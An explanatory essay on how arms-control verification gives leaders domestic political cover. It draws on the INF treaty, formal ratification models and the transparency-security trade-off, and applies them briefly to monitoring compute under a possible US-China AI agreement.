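# Verification as political cover for cooperating with an AI rival

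## What does it mean for verification to give a leader political cover?

Verification is the process of judging whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. Governments have used it most in arms control, where each side limits its weapons on the understanding that its rival will do the same. It can also give a leader political cover at home. A leader who signs an agreement with a distrusted rival has to defend it against people who expect the rival to cheat, and that is easier if the agreement does not rest on the rival's word. The best-known version of this defence is "trust but verify", the phrase US President Ronald Reagan used about his dealings with the Soviet Union in the 1980s. An American or Chinese leader who wanted the two countries to agree on limits to artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same problem at home.

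Suppose a president can sign a treaty that caps both sides at 500 missiles. If both sides comply, the country spends less and runs a smaller risk of war. If the rival cheats, the country's loss depends on how many missiles the rival hid and whether they matter militarily. The president also suffers a political loss, which depends on how naive signing the treaty looks in hindsight. Even thirty hidden missiles of no military importance could end the president's career. So a president may turn down a treaty that is worth the risk for the country because the political risk is too great.

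### Where the idea of political cover comes from

Political cover is something a leader can point to that reduces the domestic backlash against a concession or a risky agreement. Political scientists developed the idea by studying territorial disputes, where leaders face much the same difficulty. In *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, Allee and Huth (2006) asked why some governments take a border dispute to an international court when they could negotiate. They argued that a leader who expects a backlash at home against a voluntary concession would rather have a court order it. They tested this on nearly 1,500 rounds of territorial talks and found that leaders chose the legal route when they were highly accountable to a domestic opposition and when the dispute mattered a great deal to the public. This is good evidence that leaders seek cover but weaker evidence that cover works, because the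 choice of forum doesn't show how voters treated the leader afterwards.

A 2013 ruling, too recent to be in their data, illustrates the mechanism. The International Court of Justice had drawn a boundary between Burkina Faso and Niger, and Niger's justice minister, Marou Amadou, had to account for lost land. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ICJ settles boundary dispute between Burkina Faso and Niger* (2013) quotes his defence: "I think that the court sliced up the territory fairly". He added that Niger gained a little in the north and lost a bit in the south. He attributed the division to the court and hardly mentioned his own government. Israel's government had more difficulty over Taba, a strip of Sinai coast that Egypt also claimed. *The role of arbitration* recounts that the tribunal's ruling met fierce opposition inside Israel, but that Israel still withdrew after some further negotiation.

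Mediators can provide similar cover with less authority. *Pain, pressure and political cover* (Beardsley, 2010) distinguishes two ways a mediator can help a leader make an unpopular concession. The mediator can blur who was responsible for the outcome or signal that compromise was prudent. In the paper's data on international crises since the First World War, mediation was more likely where leaders risked domestic punishment for seeking peace. States seemed to need cover less where the fighting had already caused heavy losses, presumably because the public could see why a deal made sense. *Politics by Means Other than War* (Beardsley, 2006), an earlier doctoral thesis, suggests the Iran hostage crisis as an example. Domestic audiences in the United States and Iran made it too politically risky for the two governments to meet on each other's ground, so Algeria relayed the messages and hosted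 the signing.

Later work mostly supports the idea but finds some limits to it. Beardsley and Lo (2014) argue in *Third-Party Conflict Management and the Willingness to Make Concessions* that mediation has substantial limitations compared with a court or an arbitrator. Clayton and colleagues (2022) find in *Costs and Cover* that parties to civil wars are more likely to enter a ceasefire when they have some form of cover, such as ongoing mediation.

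None of these studies is about inspectors, so applying findings about courts to verification needs some care. A court takes the decision out of the leader's hands, whereas a president who accepts an inspection regime still chose to sign and has nobody else to blame. Verification changes what the president must defend, from the rival's good faith to the quality of the checks. That is close to Beardsley's signal of prudence and has little to do with blurred responsibility. Verification also has an advantage over a court ruling because it keeps producing evidence for years after the signature.

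The most direct claim that verification gave leaders this kind of cover concerns the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987 to abolish their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) credits the treaty largely to trust between the two men, but argues that neither could have won over the deeply suspicious people in his own government without intrusive verification. This is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, so it can't be tested.

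### Four jobs that people confuse

Verification serves at least four purposes. It deters cheating, because a government that expects to get caught has less reason to try. It detects cheating in time for the other side to respond. It builds confidence between the parties, because each inspection that finds nothing wrong makes future compliance a little more believable. It also reassures sceptics at home, which gives a leader political cover. People arguing about whether an agreement is "verifiable" often switch from one purpose to another without saying so, and this matters most when they switch between detection and reassurance.

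In the earlier example of a cap of 500 missiles, suppose the rival hides thirty more in a cave. Under one version of the treaty, American inspectors live beside the rival's missile factory, count the missiles at every declared base and film the destruction of the surplus. They have no right to visit the cave, so they probably won't find the hidden missiles, but the president still has film, inspectors' names and a running count to show doubters. Under another version there are no inspectors, but satellites and intercepted messages would expose the cave within a week. The president can't explain how without teaching the rival what to conceal, so a hostile senator has to take the word of the person with the most to gain from the assurance. The second treaty is better at detecting cheating, but the first is better at reassuring doubters.

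Both patterns have real counterparts. In January 1988 Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, defended the INF treaty before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports that he told the senators some missiles might stay hidden in the Soviet Union and that no verification regime could rule this out. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2012). Then in early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty covered, and Washington learned that three Eastern European countries held them. The physicist David Hafemeister, a former Senate staff member, puts the number at 72 (Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*). The Soviets said the transfers predated the treaty's entry into force. Whether or not that was so, the verification regime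 the Senate had accepted had not revealed the missiles. Inspection was not the only reason for the vote, but Nitze's admission did not stop the Senate from approving the treaty.

The opposite failure occurred a few years earlier. The arms treaties of the 1970s relied on satellites and similar means, and the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* cites an American general, John Chain, who testified in 1985 that the Soviets had complied with the large majority of them. This record did little to reassure the hardliners in Reagan's first administration. According to Wheeler and colleagues, they held as an article of faith that the nature of the Soviet state was itself a reason to assume cheating. They therefore took apparent compliance as a sign of how well Moscow concealed its violations, and no sensor can reassure someone who reasons that way.

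### Collecting information and judging it

Arms control specialists distinguish monitoring, which is collecting information, from verification, which is making a judgement based on it. Sceptics have also insisted on this distinction. *The Verification Issue*, a critique from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, says that one false assumption of earlier policy was that the ability to monitor is largely equivalent to the ability to verify.

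An episode Hafemeister describes shows how much the two can differ. In 1987 six American agencies had to decide whether Soviet underground explosions had exceeded the size limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The answer depended on a correction for the different geology of the American and Soviet test sites, because the same explosion produces a different seismic signal in different rock. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought a violation was probable, but the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation. His successor, George H. W. Bush, withdrew the charge in 1990, after American instruments had taken direct measurements at the Soviet site. Hafemeister, who took part in the dispute as the State Department's technical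 lead on testing, believes that politics shaped the 1987 finding.

The information comes mainly from national technical means and on-site inspection. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intercepts, which let it monitor a rival without entering the rival's territory. The 1970s treaties limiting strategic weapons forbade each side to interfere with the other's systems or hide prohibited activity from them. On-site inspection puts people inside the rival's facilities, for a visit or for years. The INF treaty was the first US treaty to allow American and Soviet inspectors on each other's territory (Carnegie Endowment, 2007), and it provided for continuous monitoring of the missile factory at Votkinsk. In ADST's *The INF Treaty Part III* (2016), one American participant calls its verification regime both the most stringent ever and "obviously not perfect".

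Inspectors are easier to show to the public than satellites, but they may not see more. Allan Krass's *Verification*, a 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued that on-site inspection has serious political and technical limitations that make it much less useful than many people in the West supposed. If he was right, on-site inspection may be the most reassuring form of monitoring partly because people overestimate how useful it is.

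### How much is enough

No verification regime detects every violation, so governments need a standard for which ones it must detect. Hafemeister reproduces the standard that Nitze gave the Senate during the INF hearings. Verification is effective if, when the other side exceeds the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States can detect the violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Detection and response together must take less time than the rival needs to turn the violation into an advantage. A violation too small to yield an advantage does not count against the regime.

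Nitze used this standard to explain why hidden missiles need not defeat the treaty. In a December 1987 speech, included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he conceded that the Soviets might keep some missiles in secret. But he argued that they could not test the missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without detection, and that a missile force decays without tests, trained crews or bases. He added that the prospect of detection and response would discourage the attempt.

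The argument is strategically sound but awkward to use as political cover, because a leader who makes it is telling the public in advance that some cheating may go unnoticed and that this is acceptable. An opponent will quote that admission. Reagan had made the argument harder to use in 1985, when he told Congress that his administration would accept nothing less than strict compliance with every provision. Secretary of State James Baker narrowed the gap between the two standards in 1992, during hearings on the START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. He repeated Nitze's definition and added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk to security.

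Technical experts alone cannot decide what counts as militarily significant. Wheeler and colleagues point out that the threshold depends on how decision-makers see the risks and consequences of a rival's breakout. Two officials with identical satellite photographs can disagree about whether fifty extra missiles matter. How much access to seek is also a political choice, because inspections are reciprocal. Nitze said in the same speech that only inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, but that giving Soviet inspectors such access to American territory was not in the American interest. Washington accepted less certainty about the Soviet Union in order to keep some of its own sites closed.

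Krass observed that verification depends on secret intelligence and on techniques so complex that most people could never assess them, even with full information. Secrecy helps deter violations, because a potential violator who does not know what the other side can see has more reason to be careful. But Krass wrote that it left the concerned public of the 1980s with "little more than leaks and guesswork". A leader who wants political cover may therefore have to give up some deterrence to reassure the public.

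### "Trust but verify"

"Trust, but verify" is a Russian proverb that rhymes in the original (*doveryai, no proveryai*). Reagan learned it from Suzanne Massie, an American writer on Russian history who briefed him on the country and its people. He used it so often that when he recited it at the INF signing on 8 December 1987, Gorbachev answered, "You repeat that at every meeting", and the room laughed, as RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute* recounts.

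Taken literally, the proverb is puzzling, since someone who trusts has little need to check. Wheeler and colleagues describe two ways to resolve this. In the first, verification substitutes for trust, so the more of it a government demands, the less trust there is. In the second, which they favour, intrusive verification requires some trust to begin with, because a state that admits inspectors exposes itself to exploitation. In 1986 Gorbachev had overridden his General Staff, his defence ministry and the KGB to accept inspections under an earlier agreement on conventional forces in Europe. A leader can use the phrase as political cover without resolving the puzzle, saying "trust" as a courtesy to the rival and "verify" for the audience at home. By 2015 US Secretary of State John Kerry had dropped the courtesy and was presenting the nuclear agreement with Iran as "based exclusively on verification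 and proof".

### What there would be to check in AI

An AI agreement would need something that monitors can find and count. The usual candidate is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Chips are physical goods, so they are easier to monitor than software, which anyone can copy and which takes up no room. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a data centre with many thousands of them needs a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity.

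An agreement might cap the compute used to train a single system or the number of advanced chips that one facility may operate together, or it might forbid only a particular kind of training. Monitors would have to count hardware to enforce a cap on chips, but to enforce a limit on training they would have to know what the hardware had been doing. That is harder because the same chip can train a new system one month and run an existing one for customers the next. The INF negotiators had a simpler task because, after the elimination period, any missile of the banned class was a violation wherever it was found. Nitze warned in 1987 that the next treaty, START, would need suspect-site inspections and more extensive monitoring of factories because it would set numerical limits on weapons instead of banning them. Most conceivable limits on AI would raise the same difficulty, because each side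 would keep large numbers of chips for lawful use.

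## Why would inspecting a rival change minds at home?

Leaders usually know more about an arms agreement than the people who have to approve it. A president reads the intelligence on the rival, knows what its negotiators said in private and can ask specialists whether the monitoring will work. Voters and most legislators have little of this information, so they judge the agreement partly by who signed it. A dove, a leader known to prefer compromise with the rival, has a harder time persuading them, because a dove may want to cut the armed forces so much that they would sign even if the rival looked unreliable. A hawk, a leader known to prefer confrontation, would be unlikely to sign unless the rival looked reliable.

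Inspection can give doubters a reason, independent of the president's motives, to accept an agreement. How much it helps depends on what they already believe about the rival and whether they think the inspections work.

### What a president's signature reveals

In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Kreps, Saunders and Schultz build a formal model of how an arms treaty gets through a legislature. It has three domestic actors. The president negotiates and signs the treaty. The pivotal legislator casts the deciding vote, which in the US Senate is the one that completes a two-thirds majority. The informed endorser is a legislator with expert or secret knowledge, such as a senior member of the armed services committee, whose support others take as a sign that the treaty is safe.

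In the model, the world is either in a good state, where the rival will comply, or a bad state, where it will keep its arms at the old level while the president's country cuts its own. Kreps and colleagues say the state depends on things such as the effectiveness of monitoring and verification and the rival's preferences and general trustworthiness. The president and the endorser know the state, but the pivotal legislator can only assign a probability, q, to the good one.

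Each of the three judges a level of military spending by the same formula:

U = (1 − m_D) + g · m_D / (m_D + m_F)

Here m_D is the share of the country's resources that goes to its military, which leaves (1 − m_D) for everything else, and m_F is the rival's military share. The fraction m_D / (m_D + m_F) is the country's part of the two sides' combined military effort, and it determines how much of the contested prize the country gets. The weight g is how much a person values that prize compared with consumption at home, so hawks have a higher g than doves.

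A numerical example, which is not from the paper, shows how the problem arises. Suppose the president's country spends 15 percent of its resources on its military and the rival spends 10 percent. A treaty would cut those shares to 12 and 6 percent. The table gives U for three people.

| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.5) | 1.150 | 1.213 | 1.153 |
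| Pivotal legislator (g = 0.7) | 1.270 | 1.347 | 1.262 |
| Hawk (g = 0.9) | 1.390 | 1.480 | 1.371 |

All three gain if the rival complies. If it cheats, the legislator and the hawk are worse off than with no treaty, but the dove is still slightly better off, because the dove wanted to spend less anyway. A dovish president would therefore sign whether or not the rival will comply, while a hawkish one would sign only if it will. The legislator can therefore infer from a hawk's signature that the rival will comply, but she learns nothing from a dove's, and q doesn't change.

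In the model, the president first proposes how deeply to cut, and the rival agrees if the cuts are deep enough. The endorser then supports the treaty or stays silent, and the legislator votes. Very hawkish presidents sign no treaty. Moderate presidents, including moderate doves, get their treaties ratified without an endorsement because they would not have accepted those cuts in the bad state. Only presidents who would make the cuts even in the bad state have a credibility problem.

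The legislator can't solve this by always ratifying such a president's treaty, because a dove would then send her the same treaty in the bad state. She has to reject it often enough to deter this. Let G be what the dove gains from a ratified treaty when the rival cheats, and c the political damage from a public rejection. Kreps and colleagues show in their appendix that a dove in the bad state is indifferent between sending the treaty and not sending it when the legislator ratifies with probability r = c / (c + G). If G and c are equal, she ratifies half the time, so even a dove who has negotiated a perfectly safe treaty is rejected half the time. Ratification becomes less likely the more the dove gains from the cuts when the rival cheats.

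A dove can avoid this gamble either by proposing cuts shallow enough for a hawkish endorser to support or by giving the endorser something in return for support.

### Why a paid endorsement can still be credible

In the model, an endorsement carries information even when the president has given the endorser something in return for it. The endorser cares about security, and so demands more to support a treaty that the rival will break.

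Suppose the hawk in the table is a senator from the opposition party who also gains 0.12 from denying the president a victory. If the rival will comply, the senator prefers the treaty on its merits by 0.09 and needs a concession worth at least 0.03 to support it. If the rival will cheat, the senator needs about 0.14. Colleagues who see the senator accept 0.05 can conclude that the rival will comply. They only need to believe that the senator would have demanded more for a dangerous treaty, even if they don't think the senator is disinterested.

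Kreps and colleagues expect the payment to be extra military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover, because a favour on an unrelated subject would look unseemly and undermine the endorser's claim that the whole package is safe. They call this cost the ratification premium. Adapting the saying that only Nixon could go to China, they write that Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat whom Richard Nixon beat in 1968, could have gone too, "but his ticket would have been more expensive." They use the premium to explain the defence money that Jimmy Carter offered for the SALT II treaty and Barack Obama for New START.

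The argument holds only if the other legislators see the payment and have some idea of what the endorser would have demanded in the bad state. Kreps and colleagues find that the payments were visible in their cases. It is harder for legislators to judge what the endorser would have demanded. A senator who demands a great deal may have seen worrying intelligence or may simply dislike the president, and Kreps and colleagues note that partisan bias and hawkishness are difficult to tell apart. The signal is therefore probably noisier in practice than in the model.

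Partisanship also limits what verification can do. Kreps and colleagues show that growing polarisation puts more presidents in the dove's position, raises the payments they must make and reduces the cuts they can achieve. Better inspections might persuade an opponent who worries about cheating, but they don't remove the benefit an opponent gets from defeating the president.

### Why hawks can afford to risk peace

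The ratification model leaves out elections, on the grounds that few voters follow the details of a treaty. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) makes them central. In its model, two states interact over two periods, each trying to find out whether the other will cooperate. In one state, the government faces an opposition party, and voters know which of the two is more hawkish on average. Voters watch what happens in the first period and then choose who governs in the second.

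When trust is low but continued conflict is damaging, Schultz finds that the leader most likely to start cooperating is a moderate hawk, someone with moderate preferences from the more hawkish party. If the rival takes advantage of an overture, voters will want someone tougher. This hurts a dove more than a hawk, because the hawk's party already has the tougher reputation. A dove who expects to lose office over one betrayal may not try at all, even when the attempt is worth the risk for the country.

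Schultz concludes that dovish leaders are better at getting cooperation from a rival in the short run, although cooperation is most likely to last when a hawk started it. *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, which reports survey experiments on Americans, also finds that foreign doves are better than foreign hawks at eliciting cooperation. So the leader whom the rival finds easiest to believe may be the one whom people at home trust least. Verification is most valuable to that leader because it can supply credibility at home.

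### How much checking would persuade a legislator?

Kreps and colleagues treat monitoring as one part of the good or bad state, so their model doesn't specify how much monitoring a doubtful legislator would need. A simpler calculation, with illustrative numbers, can separate monitoring from the state.

Suppose the legislator gains 1 if the treaty passes and the rival complies. She loses 3 if the rival cheats and nobody notices, and 0.5 if the rival cheats but monitors catch it in time to respond. She believes that the rival will comply with probability q, and that monitors would catch cheating in time with probability d. If the rival cheats, her expected loss is 0.5d + 3(1 − d), which simplifies to 3 − 2.5d. She accepts the treaty if her expected gain exceeds her expected loss:

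q > (1 − q)(3 − 2.5d)

Without verification, d is zero, and she accepts only if q is above 0.75. The table shows how likely detection must be for her to accept at other values of q.

| Her belief that the rival will comply (q) | Chance of detection she needs (d) |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | above 0.27 |
| 0.6 | above 0.6 |
| 0.5 | above 0.8 |
| 0.4 | above 0.93 |
| one third or less | no level is enough |

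Verification matters most to people whose q is in the middle range. A legislator with a q of 0.8 would vote for the treaty anyway, and one with a q of 0.3 would reject it even if monitors caught every violation, because being cheated harms her even when she finds out. The hardliners of Reagan's first administration were a more extreme case. They would have put q near zero, and because they took apparent compliance as a sign of successful concealment, they would not have accepted a high d either.

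The example understates the value of monitoring because it holds q fixed. Inspections also deter cheating, so a legislator who believes they work should raise her estimate of compliance too. The example also shows why extra defence spending can substitute for verification. If new weapons outside the treaty reduce her loss from undetected cheating from 3 to 2, she needs a detection chance of only about 0.67 at q = 0.5, instead of 0.8.

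One prediction is that doves need verification more than hawks do. Suppose the legislator starts at q = 0.5. A dove who would sign whether or not the rival is going to comply doesn't change q, so the dove has to offer monitoring with a better than 80 percent chance of catching a violation. If a hawk would sign 90 percent of the time when the rival is going to comply, but only 30 percent of the time when it isn't, the hawk's signature raises q to 0.75, and almost any monitoring is enough. The Senate's vote on George W. Bush's 2002 Moscow Treaty with Russia fits this prediction. Critics attacked the treaty's thin verification, which relied on START I inspections, yet no senator voted against it. One treaty can't establish the pattern, though, and relations with Russia were good at the time, which would have raised q whoever was president.

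Another prediction is that verification helps only if the legislator believes the stated d. When she votes, she has no inspection results, only a description of what inspectors will be allowed to do. If a dovish president says that monitors would catch 90 percent of violations, and she thinks it equally likely that the true figure is 30 percent, she should expect them to catch 60 percent. At q = 0.5 that isn't enough. A president who badly wants the cuts has a motive to exaggerate how well the inspections would work as well as the merits of the treaty, so she has the same reason to doubt him on both.

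So it matters who certifies the monitoring. The endorser in the ratification model is well placed to do so, having seen the secret assessments and not wanting the country to be cheated. During the SALT II debate, Senator Lawton Chiles, who found the subject hopelessly complicated, told a reporter that in such cases "you look around for somebody you can trust." Military chiefs can also provide this assurance, but Kreps and colleagues point out that their support is a weaker signal because a president can often appoint like-minded officers. They regard the chiefs' support as necessary for ratification but not always sufficient.

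A leader looking for political cover might therefore do better with modest inspections that a respected hawk will vouch for than with inspections that would catch more violations but that only the administration can explain.

### Why governments refuse the inspections that would reassure

A dove might win over more legislators by asking for more inspection, but the rival has to agree to it, and thorough inspection can reveal much more than whether the rival is cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control.

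Their model has one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. An arms deal has to meet two requirements. Under what they call the transparency requirement, monitoring must make cheating visible enough that the inspected state would rather comply. Under the security requirement, monitoring must not reveal so much military information that the monitoring state would rather exploit it than keep the deal. An inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles also learns where its entrances are, how well it is guarded and what else it houses.

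The transparency requirement depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Let λ be the chance that a secret arming effort succeeds within a given period, and τ the chance that monitors detect the effort. S is the value that a deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, part of which can reward compliance. W is what the cheater gains from having the new weapons compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the inspected state complies if

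[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ λW − k

The left side is the reward a state risks losing, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Suppose, again for illustration, that S = 1, W = 5 and k = 0.05. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, monitors need to detect it about 39 percent of the time. If that chance doubles to 20 percent, they need to detect it about 94 percent of the time, so weapons that a state can build quickly need much closer monitoring.

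Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that the two sides could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing of military use beyond compliance, because the inspected state would lose nothing by opening up as far as necessary. This would be true however tempting it was to cheat, and even if the monitoring were imperfect. In their theory, then, the fear of cheating can't by itself explain why arms control fails. It fails when one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely allow. They show in an appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm and inspect each other.

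The trade-off is worse for some activities than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making the nuclear material for bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without touring the armed forces. Weapon assembly is small and quick, and could happen at many military bases. The trade-off is also worse in closed societies, where inspectors are more likely to come across something the government wants to hide for other reasons.

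### The evidence for the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on negotiations from three periods. The most vivid case is Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 American invasion. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly placed people in the inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that hid the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

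Senior American officials read Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence that it had weapons to hide. This is a serious problem for verification as political cover, because outsiders can't tell whether a state is refusing access to protect legitimate secrets or to cheat. Even a legitimate refusal gives sceptics in the other country their best argument.

The years between the world wars offer a neater comparison, because the same powers limited some weapons and not others. The Washington and London naval treaties capped large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft were much harder to track, because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military planes. Close supervision of Germany after the First World War had shown that inspectors could monitor land and air forces, but Britain refused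 to accept such inspections itself, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France as well as to potential enemies. If the French government saw how little Britain had, it might stop believing Britain's promise of help against Germany.

Coe and Vaynman compare the failed American and Soviet talks on a weapons freeze in 1964 with the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which produced agreements in 1972. They argue that the later talks succeeded because satellites meant neither side needed inspectors. They explain the INF treaty similarly, arguing that the two governments agreed once they had found inspections that revealed enough about the banned missiles without revealing too much about everything else.

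The cases are varied and the archival quotations are persuasive, but the evidence has limits. Protecting military secrets is a respectable reason to refuse inspectors, so officials may give it when their real objection is to the arms limits themselves. The claim that the Iraq War would have been avoided without the trade-off also assumes that some feasible level of access would have satisfied Washington. Other scholars doubt that any inspection could have proved Iraq had no hidden programme. Coe and Vaynman say the arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of world military spending over two centuries, but that figure measures the importance of the cases, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

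They also argue that arms control is politically difficult at home only because the trade-off leads each side to refuse the monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. That seems too strong, because some opponents would vote against any treaty signed by a president from the other party. But it may well be true of the doubters in the middle, whose votes verification has the best chance of changing.

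### What might ease the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could help. A third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying, if both sides trusted the inspector to be impartial and to keep out spies. Better sensors could let each side monitor the other remotely. More open societies should find it easier to reach agreements with each other because so much about them is already public. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), looks for an explanation in domestic politics. According to New Books Network's summary, uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make adversaries more willing to agree.

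An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, applies the trade-off to verifying limits on AI, where access that reassures one side could also expose the other's vulnerabilities. It cautions that the strategic analogy with nuclear weapons may fail, because some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. A race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may not offer that basis for restraint.

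The trade-off also affects the legislator at home, because inspections are usually reciprocal and the rival's inspectors will see her own country's secrets. In the earlier example, suppose she counts this exposure as a loss of 0.2, whether or not the rival cheats. At q = 0.5, the detection chance she needs rises from 0.8 to 0.96, and if the loss is 0.25 or more, even certain detection would not win her over. If a hawk's signature has raised q to 0.7, she needs only about 0.53. If the rival accepted inspections with a 60 percent chance of catching it, she would then support the treaty with a hawk in office but not with a dove.

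## What did "trust but verify" do for the INF treaty?

The INF treaty is the standard example of inspections persuading people who distrusted a rival to support an agreement with it. Reagan signed it after years of accusing Moscow of breaking earlier agreements, and only five senators voted against it. White House papers show that in 1987 his staff believed they could not win support for the treaty without strong verification. It is harder to establish whether they were right, because the treaty had several other things in its favour.

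### How the two sides agreed on zero

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most Western European capitals from deep inside Soviet territory. NATO decided in 1979 to base 108 American Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe unless negotiations removed the need for them. Reagan opened the talks in 1981 by offering to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped its own missiles of this class. Most analysts thought Moscow would never agree, and some supporters seem to have backed the proposal because they expected it to be refused, according to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), a history published by the Brookings Institution.

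The Soviets walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany, and came back in March 1985. Over the next two years Gorbachev gave up one Soviet condition after another, and by July 1987 he had accepted a worldwide ban that also covered shorter-range missiles. The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988 and gave the two sides three years to destroy everything it covered. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. The National Security Archive (2019) divides the American total into 677 intermediate-range and 169 shorter-range missiles, and the Soviet total into 889 and 957.

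### The offer of inspections at "any time and place"

In March 1987 the Americans proposed inspections at "any time and place". Moscow had consistently rejected strict verification before Gorbachev, so Washington seemed to risk little by making the demand. Time magazine reported that some American hardliners saw the demand for inspections of factories and missile sites at 24 hours' notice as a way to make the Soviets refuse a treaty altogether.

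The Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting. On 14 April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a verification regime that, according to the National Security Archive, went beyond what the United States was prepared to do. In June the Soviets agreed to inspections of missile factories and storage sites. In August Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze proposed extremely strict inspections of missile sites, missile factories and chemical weapons installations.

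Bohlen and colleagues give the Soviets less credit. In their account, Soviet negotiators mostly reacted to American proposals, offered few concrete ideas of their own and often tried to make the inspections less intrusive. The two accounts may differ because one describes Gorbachev, who made large offers in principle, and the other describes his delegation in Geneva, which then had to settle which buildings and containers an inspector could look into.

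Washington now had to think about Soviet inspectors at American sites. The FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the American proposal because they feared that Moscow would agree to it. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group, told Time that nobody had thought seriously about what Soviet inspections would mean in the United States. A Pentagon official said that his colleagues were furious at the thought of Soviets "tramping through" a Martin Marietta missile plant.

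On 25 August American negotiators presented a smaller plan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported that it allowed far fewer surprise inspections and dropped the idea of stationing inspectors at missile plants. State Department spokeswoman Phyllis Oakley explained that a complete ban was easier to police than the earlier plan, which let each side keep 100 warheads, because the factories would have to close. Her argument was reasonable, but there were other motives. Other officials told the newspaper the new plan removed provisions that Moscow could have used to spy on unrelated facilities, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said he wanted to be certain the Soviets did not use verification to acquire American technology.

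This is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, with the United States as the country that had too much to hide. The retreat also shows how a government can damage its own political cover. Conservatives had heard for years that only the strictest verification was acceptable, and they noticed when the United States settled for less. James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation complained that the new arrangements did not guarantee that the Soviets wouldn't cheat. Senator Orrin Hatch, usually a firm ally of the White House, predicted "a hue and cry for stronger verification measures".

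The administration kept making its main public claim after the cut. On the day of the retreat, Oakley said the regime would have the most stringent verification of any arms control agreement in history. Reagan made the same claim in September, when his negotiators presented the detailed inspection rules. The claim was probably true before and after the cut, because the arms treaties of the 1970s had relied on satellites and intercepts. But the slogan only compared the treaty with its predecessors, so voters could not learn from it how many violations inspectors would catch.

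### What the inspectors could see

Under the final regime, each side first gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers, with the coordinates of every site that held them. One set of American coordinates pointed to a lake, and the Soviets complained. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the lists and watched the other side crush, burn or cut up its equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheating on Arms Treaty Not Worth It, Experts Say*, published on the day of the signing, describes the later stages.

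For thirteen years each side could make short-notice visits to the other's declared sites, with 20 allowed a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in total. American inspectors would land in Moscow or Irkutsk and, within four hours, name the site they wanted to see. The Soviets then had nine hours to take them there, which left little time to hide a missile.

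Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The August plan had dropped this idea, but it returned because of a problem that emerged only in the last weeks of the negotiations. The first stage of the banned SS-20 was practically identical to that of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed, and the plant at Votkinsk in the Ural Mountains had made both. Bohlen and colleagues write that the similarity would have broken the treaty if the negotiators had not found a way to tell the missiles apart. American inspectors would weigh, measure and X-ray the canisters that left Votkinsk by rail, since those for the SS-25 were about three feet longer. In return, the Soviets wanted inspectors at an American plant, and the two sides settled on one at Magna, Utah, where there was no comparable problem.

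Inspectors had no right to visit undeclared sites. An official who ran the American inspections said in a talk published by the National Academies that the treaty was "not in any fashion" an anyplace, anytime inspection regime. Estimates of how many missiles the Soviets might have hidden ran as high as 300.

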